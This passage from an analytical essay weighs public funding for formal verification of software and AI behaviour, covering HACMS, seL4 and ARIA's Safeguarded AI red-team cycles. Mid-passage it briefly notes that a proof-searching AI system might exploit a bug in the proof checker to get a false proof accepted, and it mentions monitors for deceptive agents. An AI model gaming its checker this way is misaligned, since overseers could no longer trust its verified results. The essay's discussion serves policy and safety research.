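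ARIA put the money into an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write and check proofs. It also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems such as power grids, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. One reason was that high-risk AI had become openly available, and a gatekeeper protects the public only if people cannot get an equally capable model without one. Ammann adds in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

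The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. Its call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million and cites HACMS as proof that the approach can work. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, although the agency chose this focus before she took over.

The call sets up the same contest between builders and attackers, but at a much faster pace. Each Blue Team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. A central Red Team then attacks it for a week, and reviewing the results and choosing the next target takes another week. There is time for about seven cycles before the programme ends in late 2027.

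A Blue Team gets roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million and typically has two to four people. ARIA expects it to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles. At that maximum, computing would take 40% to 56% of the team's budget, whereas the seL4 team measured its effort in person-years.

ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The call also invited work on the software that runs AI models, to keep the weights secret and each customer's data separate. It suggested the proof checker as another target, because an AI system that searches very hard for proofs might find a bug in the checker and use it to get a false proof accepted.

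ARIA gives model behaviour less attention than it did. In September 2026, its *Funded projects* listed an Oxford project on certifying AI agents as active, but a project on verifying neural networks had closed. Scaling Trust, a separate ARIA programme, deals with AI agents that negotiate for their users. According to ARIA's *Funding*, the programme aims partly to "turn empirical security into provable guarantees".

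### DARPA, institutes and charities

DARPA's *expMath* describes a programme to build an AI "co-author" for pure mathematicians that proposes useful intermediate results and proves them. Harmonic and Axiom both presented their technology at its opening event. When a prospective applicant asked about uses in software and other fields, DARPA (2025) replied, "This program focuses on pure math." An AI system that gets better at proving theorems in Lean will probably also get better at proofs about code, but this programme will not supply the specifications those proofs need. The University of California, Los Angeles, has a three-year contract for up to $5.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE054*.

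Two other DARPA programmes deal more directly with model behaviour. AI Quantified seeks mathematics for guaranteeing how well a generative model performs. CLARA combines machine learning with logical reasoning so that automatic proofs can support a system's conclusions. Granted AI, a website about research grants, reports that CLARA's teams must release their software as open source.

Government AI institutes and charities mostly pay for safety research other than formal verification. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which covers mathematical theory among many other subjects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants, including some for monitors that detect deceptive agents and automated tests for biological risks. These projects do not aim to produce proofs. One exception among the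 charities is the AI for Math Fund, which awarded $18 million in 2025, partly for proof tools.

### Investors and laboratories

Harmonic alone had raised more than three times Safeguarded AI's budget by November 2025. Harmonic and Axiom both started with mathematics, where their systems' proofs are easy to check and impress investors. Companies can later sell the same skill to people who need proofs about software.

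Investment in verified products seems much smaller. Sequent, which uses AI to verify blockchain programs, raised $2.2 million, according to Disrupts' *Sequent raises $2.2m to prove smart contracts safe by maths*. Blockchain programs are an unusually good market for proofs because they often control money directly, so a thief who finds a bug can profit at once.

Investors are more willing to fund other defences. Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn after new funding* (2026) describes large investments in startups that defend against AI-driven attacks. This is good evidence of demand for security, but we can infer little from it about demand for proofs.

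The AI laboratories contribute mainly through their general models, which now write proofs and find bugs. According to ARIA's call, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them rated high-severity. After fixing those 22, a developer still wouldn't know how many remain, but a proof about the right property would settle that. The laboratories have a commercial reason to improve proof-writing and bug-finding, because they can sell these abilities to everyone, but they have less reason to write public specifications for other companies' software.

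### Verified examples and a worried customer

The table compares the conditions behind HACMS with the position today.

| Condition in HACMS | Proofs about software | Proofs about a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Verified examples already existed | Holds | Holds only for small networks and toy tasks |
| A customer had a concrete fear | Holds in part | Holds in part |
| Attackers could test the result | Holds | Holds only for narrow tasks |
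| Most results were open | Mostly holds | Unlikely for the leading models |

seL4 and CompCert convinced DARPA that HACMS "had some chance of succeeding", as Fisher and colleagues put it. They also point to rapid progress in the automatic solvers behind many proof tools. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 test problems, and the best solver of 2011 needed about 40 on the same machine.

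Software verification is in a stronger position now than it was in 2012. seL4 has been in use for years, and MIT's proof of the xv6 kernel shows that AI agents can write almost all of a large proof.

Nothing comparable exists for the behaviour of a large model.

Governments could still fund research on model behaviour. NICTA had no verified kernel when seL4's pilot project began in 2004, and research on model behaviour is closer to that stage than to the start of HACMS. The record therefore supports several grants of a few million dollars, each about what seL4 cost, before any government pays for a programme on the scale of HACMS.

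The military had a clear reason to worry in 2012, because hackers could increasingly reach the computers in its vehicles and weapons. DARPA now also cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that gained access to American telecommunications and utility networks.

Governments have a similar fear about AI-driven attacks on software. ARIA's call mentions a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In October 2026 the British government promised £130 million for AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

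But a government can be worried without being ready to buy proofs. HACMS had Boeing's helicopter to protect and Boeing's engineers to do the work. ARIA has contacts among the operators of critical infrastructure who can help with specifications, and it judges applicants partly on their plans for getting the software used, but the call does not commit any operator to using what the teams build. The American military feared a clearer threat and had a successful demonstration, and it still does not generally require proofs.

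Fears about model behaviour are harder to turn into a requirement. DARPA wants guarantees before the armed forces rely on generative AI, but "the model must perform well" is much less precise than "the helicopter must not obey a stranger".

### Attack tests and open results

ARIA's Red Team can test verified software much as the HACMS Red Team did, but has only one week per cycle for its attacks, against six weeks in HACMS. Suppose a system has one flaw and a team has an even chance of finding it in six weeks. If the team is equally likely to find it in any week, its chance of success in a single week is

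1 − (½)^(1/6) ≈ 11%.

A system that survives one such week has therefore passed a weak test. ARIA's attackers do have the advantages of watching the builders throughout the six weeks before the attack and of having AI to help them. But the same team must deal with three to five Blue Teams at once, so it may have little time to prepare for each.

Attackers can also test a gatekeeper for a narrow task. They clearly succeed if, for example, they make a chemical tank exceed its temperature limit. With a chatbot, attackers and builders may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. AI Quantified suggests a partial solution. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes how one contractor generates difficult tests outside the range of earlier ones. Researchers could check a theory that predicts how often a model will fail on such tests by comparing its predictions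 with the results, but this could not show that a particular dangerous answer will never appear.

HACMS released the quadcopter's software but not the helicopter's, and ARIA makes a similar compromise. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, but they keep ownership of the software. If they have taken no steps towards selling or deploying it within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require them to release the code.

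Open proofs may be less useful than they sound if the code stays secret. A proof about a program normally refers to the program's text, so outsiders need that text to check that the proof applies to what they are running. The problem is worse for the leading AI models, because their developers keep the weights secret and could not publish a detailed proof about the weights without revealing a lot about them.

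AI also changes faster than the technology HACMS dealt with. DARPA could plan three 18-month phases because a helicopter's computers would not change much in that time. ARIA's £18 million strand became outdated between the call for proposals and the award. ARIA's eight-week cycles are a sensible response, but large proofs don't fit easily into them. The MIT team took 102 days to verify xv6, which is more than two of ARIA's six-week building periods. Teams would have to split such a project into parts that are useful on their own, or spread it over several cycles.

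### The case for public money

The best argument for public funding is that companies can sell proof-writing AI but cannot easily charge for shared specifications and verified components. For example, thousands of firms would benefit from a verified version of the software that controls remote access to servers, but each has reason to wait for another to pay for it.

ARIA cites estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year, and that 30–40% of this comes from purely technical attacks, which don't rely on tricking employees or corrupting suppliers. On this basis, it values a robust defence at £1 trillion a year or more.

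That is the value of solving the whole problem, which no £20 million call will do. But the call needs to do very little to be worthwhile. It would repay its cost if it prevented

£20 million / £1 trillion = 1/50,000

of one year's losses. If Britain suffers about 3% of those losses, roughly its share of the world economy, the call would have to prevent about 1/1,500 of them to repay British taxpayers. Even that seems achievable if one widely used component comes out of it, though the estimates of losses are very rough.

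CSIRO's problem with seL4 was the difference between the two fractions. ARIA partly deals with this problem by normally requiring more than half of the work to take place in Britain, so the country at least gains skilled people.

Public money may also be needed after the research ends. Ammann lists the maintenance and governance of the open-source toolkit among the questions ARIA has not answered. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and investors have little reason to maintain tools that their competitors can use for free.

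### The case against

ARIA stopped paying for AI that writes proofs because it expected the laboratories to supply it anyway. This decision is the strongest evidence that some public funding is unnecessary. A government that funded such systems today would mostly compete with investors who have more money.

Cheaper proofs also weaken the argument for subsidies. In the earlier example of 20 firms that would each save $500,000, eight firms had to share the cost of a $3.5 million proof before any of them gained. With AI, the labour for a kernel like seL4 might cost between $0.4 million and $1.1 million. A single firm could pay the lower figure and still gain $100,000, and three firms would be enough to cover the higher one. Computing would add to both figures, but far fewer firms would have to cooperate.

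This argument is persuasive for proofs that resemble earlier ones. It is less persuasive for a proof that a multi-core server kernel prevents attackers from learning secrets by measuring how long operations take, because no such proof exists and an investor cannot be confident of success. The argument also does not address who would pay for upkeep.

A defence funder and the public may want different things. A military drone can reasonably obey every authorised command, as the HACMS air team assumed, but a company that sells an AI agent to the public may want it to refuse dangerous orders, even from a paying customer. A proof does not settle which behaviour is right, because that choice is made in the specification, and whoever pays for the work has a large say in what the specification requires.

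So far there is little sign that this has harmed seL4. DARPA paid to complete the mixed-criticality proof, which is useful for civilian cars, and anyone can use the result. The danger is greater for model behaviour, because obedience and refusal matter far more there than in a kernel that only separates programs. Civilian agencies such as ARIA can reduce this danger by funding specifications of their own.

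### One success among how many?

People cite HACMS because it succeeded, which makes it a biased sample of government programmes. Suppose an agency runs ten programmes, each with a 20% chance of a success on this scale. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If each programme had an 80% chance instead, at least one success would be almost certain. Someone who hears only about the best of the ten would almost always hear a success story, whether most programmes succeed or fail. If that person had picked HACMS at random before it started, its success would have been much better evidence that programmes usually succeed, because it would have been four times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one.

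The record includes some less successful efforts, such as the kernel that DARPA scaled back under CRASH, UCLA's unfinished proofs for Unix and the US Air Force's Project Guardian. But agencies write case studies about their successes more often than about their failures, so nobody can work out a reliable success rate from it.

Fisher and colleagues list eight verified systems, including file systems, a web browser and a compiler. The list helps to answer the objection by showing that formal methods also worked outside HACMS. But it contains only finished projects, so it does not show how many others their developers abandoned.

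Such programmes could be a good investment even if few of them succeed. Ten programmes at $50 million each would cost $500 million, and one success could be worth more than that. To make this argument from HACMS, a government would need to know what the programme's results have been worth, and nobody has published a good estimate.

### Grants, purchasing rules and liability

Grants suit work that may fail, such as the original seL4 proof, because the researchers get paid either way. Grants are a much worse way to find users, as the history of HACMS shows.

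By contrast, a government that buys only verified software for a particular job gives companies a reason to produce it, and pays only for working products. This rule fails if officials waive it whenever a cheaper unverified product appears, as American agencies did in the 1980s. It also requires enough suppliers. A British minister said of the country's new AI package, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." If Britain required both a proof and a British supplier, it might receive very few bids.

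Fisher and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to create demand. Developers of aircraft software already spend heavily on documents and procedures to satisfy certification rules. If regulators accepted proofs in place of some of this work, the savings could cover part of the cost of verification without a subsidy. But regulators would need staff who can judge whether a theorem covers the danger in question.

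Liability and insurance work more slowly. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues expected full proofs to remain too expensive in some industries unless regulation, liability or insurers required them. Proofs have since become much cheaper, so weaker incentives might now be enough.

Governments could already use purchasing rules to get the software around AI models verified. An agency that buys an AI service could require a proof that the isolation software keeps its data away from other customers, initially for one simple type of server. It could not write such a rule for model behaviour, because it would have no precise property to require. Liability does not have this problem, because a court can decide that an answer caused harm without a mathematical definition of harm. But a company can use any method that works to avoid paying damages, and for a large model it would probably choose testing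 and monitoring rather than proofs.
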